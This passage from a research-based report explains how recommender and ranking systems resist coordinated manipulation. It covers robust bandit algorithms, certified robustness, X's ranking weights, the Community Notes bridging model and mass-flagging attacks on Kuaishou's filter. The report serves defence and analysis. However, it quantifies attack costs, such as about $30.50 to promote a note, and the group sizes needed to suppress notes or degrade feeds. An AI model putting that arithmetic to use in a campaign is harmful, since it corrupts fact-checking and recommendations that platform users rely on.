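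- **Downwards.** When a level concludes that one product beats another, it passes this to every level below. If the new conclusion contradicts what a lower level has already recorded, FORC discards that level's ranking and those of all levels beneath it. Customers assigned to a discarded level get the ranking from the next surviving one.
- **Upwards.** Each level also uses the observations from lower levels, at a greatly reduced weight. Level 10 counts each one as 1/1,024 of its own, so the 999 fakes below it add the equivalent of only about one more.

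FORC's regret is of order F log T, where F is the number of fake users and T is the number of customers. With 1,000 fake users and a million customers, and ignoring constants, that is about 14,000, compared with about 1,000 for FAR. FORC's regret is higher because, unlike FAR, it runs without knowing F.

Golrezaei and colleagues tested both algorithms only on synthetic data. They simulated ten products, 2 million customers who looked at the first four places, and about 20,000 fake users who arrived early to promote the sixth- and seventh-best products. UCB settled on a list that included the promoted products and never recovered. Both new algorithms found the right order, though they did worse than UCB at first because they were still experimenting. FORC had less information than FAR but outperformed it, because FAR's wide margins made it slow to reach correct conclusions. The researchers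 used narrower margins than their proofs require, so the guarantees don't cover the versions they tested.

### Successors that pay less for protection

Later algorithms address a similar problem, in which an adversary changes some of the feedback and C measures the total change. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives methods for known and unknown C whose regret rises linearly with C. As in FORC, C is multiplied by logarithmic terms.

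*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm in which false clicks add to the regret (the clicks lost by not showing the best ranking) instead of multiplying it. For K items whose click rates differ by at least Δ, the regret over T rounds is of order KC + (K log T)/Δ, where C measures the amount of false clicks. Without false clicks, the first term is zero and the second matches the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

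One method divides an item's views into small blocks and checks whether most views in each block led to a click. A few false clicks matter only if they change the majority in a block. The algorithm then estimates the click rate from the share of blocks with a majority of clicks. With blocks of five, for example, a true click rate of 30% would give about 16% of blocks a majority of clicks. At a click rate of 2%, only about one block in 13,000 would have a majority, so the method would probably need a lot of data on services where people rarely click.

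In experiments based on Yelp, MovieLens and LastFM data, Ghaffari and colleagues report 91.6% less regret after 40,000 rounds than Xie and colleagues' method, and 97.4% less than a standard method without protection. However, the version for known C starts by putting every item in first place 10C times, which takes a million customers for 100 items and C = 1,000.

### Collaborative filtering that learns who is misleading it

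All these algorithms learn the same ranking for all users. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) studies personalised systems that use nearest-neighbour methods, which rely on the most similar users, as in the example with Ana and Ben. It describes an incident in which manipulation led Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people viewing a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide.

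Yan and Van Roy show that such a system may not become safer as it learns more about a user. The method selects neighbours for their similarity and doesn't check whether their earlier predictions were right, so false profiles that lead to bad predictions can stay among a user's neighbours while honest ones drop out.

They propose algorithms that do learn from such mistakes, which they call linear. The predictions of a linear algorithm are a blend of what it would learn from honest data alone and what it would learn from false data alone. It cannot tell which data is which, but each time the user rates something, the blend moves towards whichever part predicted the rating better. If a share r of the data is false and the user has rated n products, then

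average distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

The honest part starts with a weight of 1 − r, so the blend gives any series of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest part alone would give it. The blend's total log loss therefore exceeds the honest part's by at most ln(1/(1 − r)), however many products the user rates. Dividing this bound by n, the number of products rated, gives the bound on the average excess loss per product.

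Yan and Van Roy also show that the average fall in the share of correct yes-or-no predictions is at most the square root of half the distortion. This gives the approximate number of ratings a user must supply before the fall is limited to 5 percentage points, say from 80% correct to 75%:

| Share of false data | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 21 |
| 50% | 139 |

In tests on Netflix ratings with added false profiles, a nearest-neighbour method far exceeded the limit on distortion, while a linear method and a closely related one stayed below it. But the limit applies to the average distortion across everything a user rates, so a campaign for a single film could badly distort predictions for that film while hardly affecting the average. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge this, and they present their algorithms as examples of a useful property rather than as designs to copy.

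### Training a model to withstand shifts

Modern recommenders usually represent each user and item by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predict a match when the two lists fit well. False profiles work by shifting these numbers. Adversarial training prepares a model for this by deliberately shifting them during training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, write the goal as minimising

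L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

where Θ (theta) stands for all the embeddings, L is the prediction error, and Δ is the most harmful shift within a size limit. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the shifted version counts. At each step the computer finds the worst small shift, then adjusts the embeddings so that predictions remain good with and without it.

Adversarial training often makes recommenders more accurate, although it tends to make image recognition models less accurate on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified system with one item, that it lowers the error in the next round of training, with or without false profiles, provided the shifts it applies to the embeddings are small enough. This limit differs between users, so their method, PamaCF, applies larger shifts to users with larger embeddings. They report that PamaCF improved recommendation quality by an average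 of 13.84% over the original models and cut the success of attacks by an average of 44.92% compared with the best earlier defence.

Newer attacks have reduced that advantage. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) strengthened three existing attacks and tested each on two recommenders with film ratings. PamaCF lowered the strengthened attacks' scores by 17% to 39%, but in all six tests the strengthened attack still did better against PamaCF than the original did with no defence. The strengthened attacks also succeeded against the two other defences tested, one that removes suspected fake users and one, called APT, that adds simulated fake users to the training data.

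An operator can combine robust training with detection. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less weight in training. A genuine user wrongly rated as suspicious loses some influence but keeps the account.

### Guarantees that hold against attacks nobody has tried

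A provable guarantee avoids this contest because it covers every possible set of false profiles up to a stated number. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the first such guarantee for recommenders in *PORE*. They call a system (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r of the items recommended to that user are still recommended after up to e fake users are added, whatever their ratings.

PORE can turn any recommender into one of these:

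1. Choose a small random group of users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Repeat this many times with different groups.
3. Recommend the items that the resulting models suggest most often.

A few fake users cannot get into most of the groups. In a dataset of 6,040 users with groups of 500, one added fake would be in about 8% of the groups. Ten fakes would leave about 42% of the groups clean, or 71% with groups of 200. An item is certain to stay on the list if its lead in the vote is too large for the models trained on contaminated groups to overturn. Smaller groups therefore protect against more fakes, but groups that are too small make each model less accurate.

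Without an attack, the loss in accuracy was small. The table shows the share of the top ten recommendations that were films the user had rated but the researchers had held back from training. IR recommends films similar to those the user liked, and BPR learns embeddings.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary system | With PORE |
|---|---|---|
| 943 users, IR | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 943 users, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
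| 6,040 users, IR | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| 6,040 users, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Jia and colleagues normally trained 100,000 models, but only 1,000 on a dataset of 10 million ratings because each model took longer to train. Training even 1,000 would be difficult for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

PORE guarantees only that some of the original recommendations will stay, and the guaranteed number can fall to zero as the share of fake users grows. Even if six of ten recommendations are certain to stay, a campaign might still put its song in one of the other four places. Jia and colleagues left a limit on the promotion of chosen items to future work. Their proof covers only added users, so it does not directly apply to fans who change how they use their existing accounts.

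*Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) does limit promotion, but only promotion through an item's cover and title, which the seller controls. A recommender may rely on these to rank new items, which have few clicks. The paper's method caps how much they can contribute. With the cap, the strongest attack the researchers found gained 5.4 points, 81% less than without it, and they prove that no change to the cover or title could gain more than 7.5 points on average. Overall nDCG fell by about 4%, from 0.0469 to 0.0451, while recommendations of new items improved. Nobody has yet shown that a similar cap on user signals would lower nDCG as little.

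### Choosing which signals to count

An operator can also make a ranking harder to move by relying on signals that are expensive to fake. The weights that X, then called Twitter, published in April 2023 show how much this choice matters. Its model predicted the probability that a user would take each action on a post, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. These were the positive weights:

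| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Watch at least half of the video | 0.005 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Open the conversation and stay for two minutes | 10 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to a post | 11 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |

The model also gave negative weights to reports and other signs of dislike. X has since replaced this system. The code it released in January 2026 still combines weighted predictions but leaves out the weights.

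The weights apply to predictions, so a false reply becomes training data that may raise the predicted chance of other people replying, rather than adding 13.5 points directly to a post's score. Rare actions need larger weights to have much effect. If the model predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply that the author engages with, the like contributes 0.025 to the score (0.5 × 0.05) and the reply contributes 0.15 (75 × 0.002). A campaign that doubled the predicted chance of such a reply would raise the score as much as one that added 30 percentage points to the chance of a like.

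That makes the largest weight questionable. An author promoting a post can perform half of the action and have friends perform the other half. The operator could count such exchanges only between people who rarely interact, or give less weight to repeated ones. An ordinary reply takes more effort than a like, but perhaps not 27 times more, and people also reply to posts that make them angry. Spending two minutes in a conversation is better evidence of interest, though a bot can leave a page open, just as fans of Korean pop left songs playing on mute.

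The stress test shows how cheaply a campaign can fake each signal. To set the weights, an operator also needs to know how well genuine signals predict user satisfaction. A purchase that the buyer keeps is expensive to fake and a good sign of satisfaction. Views are cheap to fake, and they predict satisfaction poorly because people often regret what they watched. For signals in between, the operator can reduce the weights of those that give a campaign the most exposure for its money.

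Operators can use surveys to measure satisfaction. If the operator chooses respondents at random, a group with 0.05% of accounts will get about 0.05% of the invitations, however eager its members are. The group may still supply a larger share of the answers if ordinary users ignore the survey, so the operator should compare response rates and limit each person to one answer. Surveys are too infrequent for ranking every post, but the operator can use them to decide which everyday signals should get the most weight.

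## Rewarding agreement between groups that usually disagree

Caps on individual accounts don't reduce a large group's share of the votes. Bridging gives that share less weight because it ranks items by approval from people who usually disagree with each other, instead of by total approval. The thousandth like from people who always like the same things therefore adds almost nothing.

The best-documented example is Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2025 contributors had submitted 127 million ratings on 1.85 million notes,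 and 7.9% of the notes had helpful status. Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems.

Community Notes ranks notes to determine whether a correction appears under a post, but it does not set the order of posts in a feed.

### What each part of the score absorbs

The core of the system is a form of collaborative filtering. It counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, and predicts each rating as

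predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

| Term | Name | What it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Global mean | How favourably contributors rate notes in general (about 0.17) |
| iᵤ | Rater intercept | How generous this rater is compared with others |
| fᵤ × fₙ | Rater factor times note factor | Support or opposition that follows from the rater's usual viewpoint |
| iₙ | Note intercept | Whatever approval the other terms leave unexplained |

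The model learns the factors from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics, by placing people who rate alike near each other on a single scale. Selvam and colleagues say this scale typically matches political orientation. A note qualifies for display if its intercept is at least 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to further checks.

### Why one camp cannot vote a note through

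Suppose raters belong to two camps, with camp A at +0.5 on the scale and camp B at −0.5. Every rater has the same baseline (μ + iᵤ) of 0.34. Everyone in camp A rates a note helpful and everyone in camp B rates it not helpful. A note factor of 1 and a note intercept of 0.16 predict all these ratings exactly:

- Camp A: 0.34 + 0.16 + (0.5 × 1) = 1
- Camp B: 0.34 + 0.16 + (−0.5 × 1) = 0

The factor term explains all of the disagreement, and the intercept stays far below 0.40. More votes from camp A don't change this, because the same two values already predict them.

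The real calculation also applies penalties that pull every value towards zero, which stops a few ratings from producing a large value. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on a note's intercept has the same effect as about nine imaginary ratings of zero. The penalty on the factor is a fifth as large. The table includes both penalties and keeps the raters' values fixed.

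| Ratings from camp A | Ratings from camp B | Share helpful | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 helpful, 10 not | 50 helpful, 10 not | 83% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 100 helpful | 20 not | 83% | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 helpful | 20 not | 98% | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 helpful | none | 100% | 0.73 | 0.29 |

The first two notes have the same totals, but only the first passes. In the third row, another 900 helpful ratings from camp A raise the intercept by just 0.01.

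The last row shows why the penalties differ. If nobody from camp B has rated a note, there is no way to tell from the ratings whether camp A likes it because it is good or because it suits their views. The heavier penalty on the intercept makes the model attribute more of the support to viewpoint. In this example the intercept can never exceed 0.29, however many people in camp A rate the note. With equal penalties it could reach 0.53, and the note would pass on one camp's support alone. The limit would be higher for a camp nearer the centre of the scale, so X also requires a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side.

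The same arithmetic makes notes easier to block than to promote. A note needs support from both camps, so either camp can come close to vetoing it. For example, twelve more "not helpful" ratings from camp B would push the score of the first note in the table under 0.40.

Organised groups have tried to influence which notes X's Community Notes displays. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and won helpful status in about three hours. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute, found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another. The timing of the Kennedy note's loss of status fits a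 successful campaign but doesn't prove one. X keeps recalculating scores as ratings arrive, so a displayed note can also lose its status through ordinary disagreement (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*).

### Trying the idea on feeds

X has taken a small step towards applying bridging to posts. The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* (2025) reports that X was running a pilot by July 2025. A small group of Community Notes contributors with a wide range of viewpoints rated posts that X selected using early likes. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that the ratings would not affect a post's reach, but might one day help it highlight posts "liked by people who normally disagree".

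Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed real feeds. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that altered the posts they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five new rankings or to the platforms' usual ones. Three of the five used some form of bridging:

- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
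- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also lowered posts with insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.

Only the second had a statistically significant effect on partisan hostility, which it reduced by 0.042 standard deviations. Averaged over all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day on average but fell under Diverse Approval. People also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mostly because of the two rankings that did not use bridging. A bridging feed therefore seems unlikely to harm a platform much, although its benefits were small.

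The trial did not test resistance to campaigns, and its version of bridging would fail in different ways from X's. Classifiers scored posts on their content, so a group could not raise a post's bridging score by liking it, but an author could learn to write posts that score well. The first two rankings only reordered posts that the platform had already selected, so a campaign that manipulated the platform's own ranking could still get its posts into the pool.

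Another limit of vote-based bridging, which matters most to entertainment services, is that it discounts agreement only among people whom the model places on the same side. A singer's fans probably come from every part of the political spectrum, so on a political scale their joint approval would look like broad consensus. A music service would have to learn a scale from its own listeners' disagreements, and one scale might not be enough to separate fan clubs from everyone else. But Selvam and colleagues warn that a model with more dimensions may start to bridge differences that don't matter, such as writing style or taste in humour.

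### Simulated raters who vote in bad faith

Two studies have measured how well the Community Notes model resists manipulation. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, so they knew how helpful each note really was. They generated about 1.84 million ratings in a pattern that matched X's data, ran X's open-source algorithm on them, and compared its decisions with the correct ones. Some raters were "bad", meaning they treated notes that deserved publication as unhelpful.

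| Bad raters | Share of all raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished, in the most favourable realistic setting |
| Acting independently against any helpful note | About 12% | No helpful notes published |
| Coordinating against notes with one viewpoint | About 20% | No helpful notes with that viewpoint published, and others unaffected |
| Coordinating, where honest raters are polarised or choose notes by viewpoint | 5–19%, depending on the conditions | 90% of the targeted helpful notes unpublished |

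The uncoordinated raters needed smaller numbers because they attacked every helpful note, whereas the coordinated group attacked only those on one side and rated the rest honestly. The coordinated attack is probably more useful to a political campaign, since it suppresses one side's corrections and leaves the other's in place.

The algorithm filters out unreliable raters, defined as those whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked well against small numbers of uncoordinated bad raters. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they changed the final decisions, so their ratings began to match and the filter stopped removing them. Against coordinated groups, most of the raters it removed were honest.

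The first row of the table shows how many helpful notes the system fails to publish even without an attack. When honest raters varied widely in generosity, more than 80% of helpful notes went unpublished. In a separate test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, only 1.3% did. This suggests that the main problem is a shortage of ratings, since real contributors rate only a tiny share of notes.

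These percentages are a poor guide to the size of a real campaign. Five percent of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's June 2025 data would be nearly 58,000 people, but the simulation scattered its bad raters across notes at random, while a real group would send its members to the few notes it cared about. Truong and colleagues also counted a note as published if it met the two basic criteria on intercept and factor, without applying X's later checks.

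In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1% as the coordinated group grew. This suggests that an operator could detect an attack by watching for a sudden drop in published notes that favour one side. The operator would need an outside way to tell which side a note favours, because the model's own estimates become less accurate during an attack.

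### How few ratings can change a real note

Selvam and colleagues tested promotion instead, using X's real notes and ratings. For each recent note, they estimated the smallest number of added ratings that would lift its intercept over the threshold. They ran the tests offline and changed no notes on X. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and a fifth had been an intern there.

Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have moved as many as 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median, or 7.0% under a more cautious assumption about the range of viewpoints the group could imitate. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be moved with so few ratings.

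The weakness arises because the model infers viewpoints from each account's past ratings, without independent evidence of what the account's owner believes. The model can therefore treat a group of accounts controlled by one person as several people who disagree. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. Bridging makes the number of supporters less important, but it gives manipulators a reason to fake a range of viewpoints.

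Their cost model identifies where an operator could make this harder:

cost = preparation + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost per account) + (ratings needed × cost per rating)

Ten ratings of a single note on Community Notes would cost an estimated $30.50, assuming each rating needs its own account at $3 a month and five cents of labour. Accounts make up nearly all of that total, and preparation costs almost nothing. Community Notes requires each account to be at least six months old and to have a phone number from a trusted carrier, but the estimate includes only one month of phone costs.

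Every defence in the model has a price for honest contributors:

| Change | What it would do to an attack | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Stop publishing code and data | Make preparation harder | Outsiders can no longer check the system |
| Stricter identity checks | Make each account more expensive | Some legitimate contributors cannot join |
| Puzzles that block automation | Make each rating more expensive | Fewer people rate, and more slowly |
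| A higher threshold | Require more ratings | Good notes appear later or not at all |
| Ratings from a random sample | Require many more accounts | Little, because everyone can still rate |

X has adopted the last of these. People can still rate any note they choose, but X also asks selected contributors to rate particular notes. It then calculates a second score from the requested ratings alone, and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. If a note's sample contains 1% of contributors, a manipulator needs about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, which raises the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000.

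That would deter a prankster but not a government. It also works better against a small, hidden group than against a large, real one, because the large group would get places in the sample in proportion to its size, as in a random survey.

Requesting ratings from randomly chosen contributors helps only if they respond. X marks these requested ratings in its public data. Among 11,498 notes that Laprevotte examined for a different purpose, only 5.5% had at least three requested ratings of "helpful" or "not helpful". If X's filter depends on the same kind of ratings, it may have little data for many notes.

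### X's other layers

Selvam and colleagues stress that they tested only the core model. X runs several other checks on top of it:

- A search for cliques looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, much like the detectors that compare behaviour logs. X can drop their ratings, or recalculate scores without them and see which notes change most.
- Another check recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings.
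- If many raters attach critical tags to a note, such as one for unreliable sources, the note needs an intercept of 0.50 instead of 0.40.
- Stabilisation periods delay notes that have just qualified. X's documentation, updated in March 2025, sets a minimum of 30 minutes for every note. A separate model can add up to 180 minutes if it predicts that the note will lose its status, and one of the things it considers is whether ratings arrived in a burst.

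These layers support the reply that tests of the core model understate the whole system's resistance. A group that reuses its accounts on many notes makes its pattern easier to find. A bad note that gets through also becomes visible to ordinary contributors, whose ratings may remove it. The $30.50 estimate does not account for any of this, so it does not show that anyone can reliably buy a false note for that price.

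The reply has two weaknesses. Nobody has published a measurement of how many attacks the complete system stops, so outsiders don't know how much the layers help. Most of the layers also work by holding notes back, through delays or higher thresholds, which can stop a bad note from appearing but cannot restore a good note that a group has voted down. X does have a small protection against removal, which in some cases lets a displayed note's score fall to 0.39 before the note loses its status. The search for cliques could also discard a group's hostile ratings, but it would probably struggle to detect thousands of Telegram subscribers who each rate one note and have never acted together before.

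Some of the simplifications in Selvam and colleagues' test could also make the core model look more resistant than it is. Their step-by-step search may miss the smallest combination of ratings that would work, so the true number needed could be lower. An operator should therefore use the core model's result to judge how much protection the other layers must provide.

### Open code and data

All this research was possible because X publishes the algorithm's code and its ratings data, with a delay of 48 hours. Analysts said the same about their own work in a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. Truong and colleagues had to study X's system because neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its algorithm or data. Outsiders therefore can't find out whether those platforms' versions are just as easy to manipulate or much harder.

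The same openness helps manipulators because anyone can run the published code to estimate what the model has learned about each rater and note. This is why Selvam and colleagues estimate that preparation costs so little. The 48-hour delay hides the latest ratings, but a contributor's viewpoint changes slowly, so older ratings are still useful to manipulators. The researchers see no way to raise this cost meaningfully without giving up some transparency, and they expect the cost to fall as AI models improve.

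There is a good case for keeping the ranking system open. X deployed its random-sample filter before the researchers published the attack, and it also released the filter's code. A secret system would have had the same underlying weakness, because any model that infers viewpoints from ratings has it, but fewer people would have been looking for a fix. The strongest protections also don't depend on secrecy. For example, a manipulator who knows exactly how random sampling works still can't choose who is in the sample.

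### Slow and missing notes

A defence that requires agreement between opponents is slow, and it works worst on the subjects where organised groups are most active. Truong and colleagues cite a study of X's first four years in which only 8.3% of submitted notes reached helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox*, an analysis by a think tank that studies disinformation, found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its helpful note. Most people who see a post see it in its first few hours. Accurate notes about politically charged events often never appeared, while about half of the displayed notes concerned soft news such as culture and lifestyle.

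Part of the delay comes from the nine imaginary ratings of zero. With the baseline of 0.34 used earlier, a note needs 14 ratings to reach 0.40 if everyone in both camps finds it helpful, and 39 if five in six people in each camp do. Laprevotte found that a third of about 530,000 notes that had failed only the intercept test had a good enough average but too few ratings. Waiting often doesn't help, because 44% of the older notes in that group received no further ratings from eligible contributors after their first day.

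X has responded with a second scoring model, which since late 2025 has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte's proposal, from November 2026, is to publish by precedent. If X has already displayed notes with weaker support, it should display this one too. For each note, the rule measures the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with extreme viewpoints. It does this separately for the two sides of the scale, which gives eight measures. A note is publishable if it meets four conditions:

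1. It does at least as well on all eight measures as each of five notes that X has already displayed.
2. No note that X has judged unhelpful does at least as well as this one on all eight.
3. Its total support reaches a minimum, equal to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet the first three conditions after one more rating, as hostile as possible, from either side.

The rule also prevents mild support from hurting a note, which can happen under the current score. A "somewhat helpful" rating from someone with a baseline of 0.34 is only 0.16 above that baseline, so it can pull a note's intercept back below 0.40. Selvam and colleagues found that in rare cases a "not helpful" rating can even raise the intercept. Under the precedent rule, a rating above the rater's baseline cannot disqualify a note, as long as the rater estimates and the list of precedents stay fixed.

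Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X displayed. Notes chosen by both the rule and X would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the rule. Laprevotte judged quality using ratings that X had requested from random contributors and that the rule had not used. Of these ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the additional notes, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X displayed. About a third of the notes added early would no longer have qualified when X locked their status, two weeks after they were created. Rechecking notes until then would leave 22,351 additional notes, with 91.0% of their ratings "helpful", about the same as for X's own.

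The rule also shifts the balance between the two kinds of manipulation. Laprevotte simulated attacks by groups of established accounts, first on the core model alone and then on a combined system that displays a note if either the core model or the new rule accepts it. The last column shows the results with an added safeguard, which requires a note to qualify even without its strongest supporting rating.

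| | Core model | With the precedent rule | With the extra safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed notes that one account could remove | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Pending notes that five accounts could promote | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| Additional notes displayed | – | 35,945 | 19,927 |
| Median time saved | – | 53 minutes | 10 minutes |

Because a note now needs to pass only one of two tests, a group will find it much harder to remove notes and easier to promote them. The safeguard partly offsets the easier promotion, but it also eliminates nearly half of the additional notes and most of the time saved.

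## Protecting "not interested" buttons, reports and downvotes

A group that wants to suppress something can also use complaint buttons such as "not interested", mute, block, report and downvote. These negative signals need their own defence because ordinary users send so few of them. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Only about 29% of users had flagged any video as unwanted, and 60% of those users had flagged fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw.

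Suppose a million people see a video, and 5% like it while 0.1% press "not interested". A thousand organised users would raise likes by only 2% but double the "not interested" presses.

The operator can't ignore the "not interested" button, because it protects people from things they don't want to see and other signals are a poor substitute. Kuaishou's users watched about the same proportion of each video whether or not they flagged it, so the company could not have identified unwanted videos from viewing time alone. Even with the button, about 8% of users in the study saw a video again after flagging it.

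### One cutoff for everyone

De Toni and colleagues designed a recommender that guarantees the button has an effect. It predicts how likely each user is to flag each video, and removes videos whose predicted risk is above a cutoff. The cutoff is the same for every user, and the system sets it from the past flags of a sample of users, called the calibration set.

The operator first chooses α, the largest share of unwanted videos it will accept in people's recommendations on average. A video stays if 1 minus its predicted risk is at least λ, so a higher λ means a stricter filter. With Q users in the calibration set, the system picks the lowest λ that satisfies

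(Q/(Q + 1)) × R(λ) + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α

R(λ) is the average share of recommended videos that the calibration users flagged with the filter set to λ. The last term on the left allows for the next user flagging everything. As long as future users resemble the calibration users, the average share of unwanted videos will not exceed α.

De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, examined what happens when some of the calibration users are working together. If K of them flag everything they see, the limit on unwanted videos for everyone else falls from α to

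α − K/(Q + 1)

With Q = 4,000, K = 40 and α = 2%, the group uses up about one percentage point, which leaves other users a limit of about 1%. The system can only meet this lower limit by removing many more videos, most of which those users would never have flagged.

The table shows how the cutoff moves, using invented figures for ordinary users.

| λ | Share that ordinary users flag | Average once 40 of the 4,000 flag everything |
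|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.9% | 1.9% |

After the allowance for the next user, the average has to be below about 1.98%. A λ of 0.6 is strict enough without the group, but with the group λ has to be 0.8. Tightening the filter doesn't lower the group's own contribution, because its members flag whatever still gets through. If the group had 80 members, no cutoff that let new videos through would satisfy the rule, and if the operator promised a stricter limit, a smaller group could have the same effect.

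### What small groups did to the Kuaishou recommendations

De Toni and colleagues tested this on the Kuaishou data, with a calibration set of about 4,000 users and a target of cutting unwanted content by 25%. They simulated groups made up of between 0.1% and 1% of the users, whose members flagged 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw. The groups chose which videos to flag at random or by category, number of likes, position in the list, or the system's own risk predictions, which outsiders normally cannot see.

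A group of 40 people, 1% of the users, lowered everyone else's nDCG by up to 20%, even though its members flagged no more than 1% of their videos.

The paper's charts use a measure called "reduction", which is the fall in nDCG divided by the group's share of users. For a group with 0.2% of users, a reduction of 40 means that nDCG fell by 0.08 (40 × 0.002), not by 40%. The measure is useful for comparing groups of different sizes, but it can make a small loss look large. Four users who each flagged 0.1% of their videos achieved a reduction of up to 5, which is a fall in nDCG of only 0.005.

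A group also had to know the risk predictions to cause the 20% loss. When 0.2% of users flagged a tenth of their videos, they lowered nDCG by about 10% if they knew the predictions and by about 2% if they relied on public like counts. The share of relevant videos that reached the top 20 fell by about 60% in the first case and 10% in the second. Groups without the predictions had hardly any effect when their members flagged less than 1% of what they saw.

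Users who flag a tenth of the videos they watch are conspicuous. The average user in the data watched about 7,400 videos in the month, so flagging a tenth of them would take around 25 presses a day. Fewer than 4% of the users who flagged anything flagged even 1% of their videos. An operator could therefore catch the cruder groups by checking how often each account presses the button. It should not rely on keeping the predictions secret, though, because De Toni and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a recommender's scores.

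Most of the lost quality came from repetition. When the filter removes too many new videos, the system fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. Under the strongest attack, up to 80% of recommendations were repeats. Repeats could also set off a feedback loop without any campaign, because some people press "not interested" when they are bored of seeing the same videos. Their presses would tighten the filter, which would cause more repeats.

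The groups could not target one kind of video. De Toni and colleagues compared a group that flagged every video in one category, about 10% of what its members saw, with a group that flagged the same proportion at random. The category lost about the same exposure in both cases, because the cutoff depends on how many recommended videos people flag, not which ones.

This result may not hold on a live platform, because the researchers recalculated only the cutoff, not the risk predictions. If an operator also retrained the predictions on the group's flags, the system could start predicting that people dislike the category and filter it more heavily.

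A stricter filter can also harm some categories by accident. In a test with no organised group, users flagged two categories at the same rate, about 0.2%. When the target was to halve unwanted content, one category kept roughly the same exposure and the other lost nearly 30%, because the risk predictions were spread differently in each category. A campaign that forces the filter to tighten could therefore hurt creators it wasn't targeting.

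### A separate cutoff for each user

De Toni and colleagues' remedy is to calculate each user's cutoff from that user's own records. The formula stays the same, except that Q counts that user's records instead of the users in a shared sample. An organised group can then tighten only its own members' filters.

In a test against the strongest attack, with 1% of users taking part, individual cutoffs raised ordinary users' nDCG by 0.3 and the share of relevant videos in the top 20 by 0.4 compared with a shared cutoff. They also reduced repeats by about 99%. The system had to filter or replace only about 1.5 videos in each list of 20, and it still kept unwanted content within the limit.

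Part of this gain would occur even without a campaign, because most people rarely flag anything and a cutoff that reflects a few frequent flaggers is too strict for them. De Toni and colleagues had already found this in 2025, in data without an organised group. Sincere people who press the button often can impose their preferences on everyone else, much as a campaign does.

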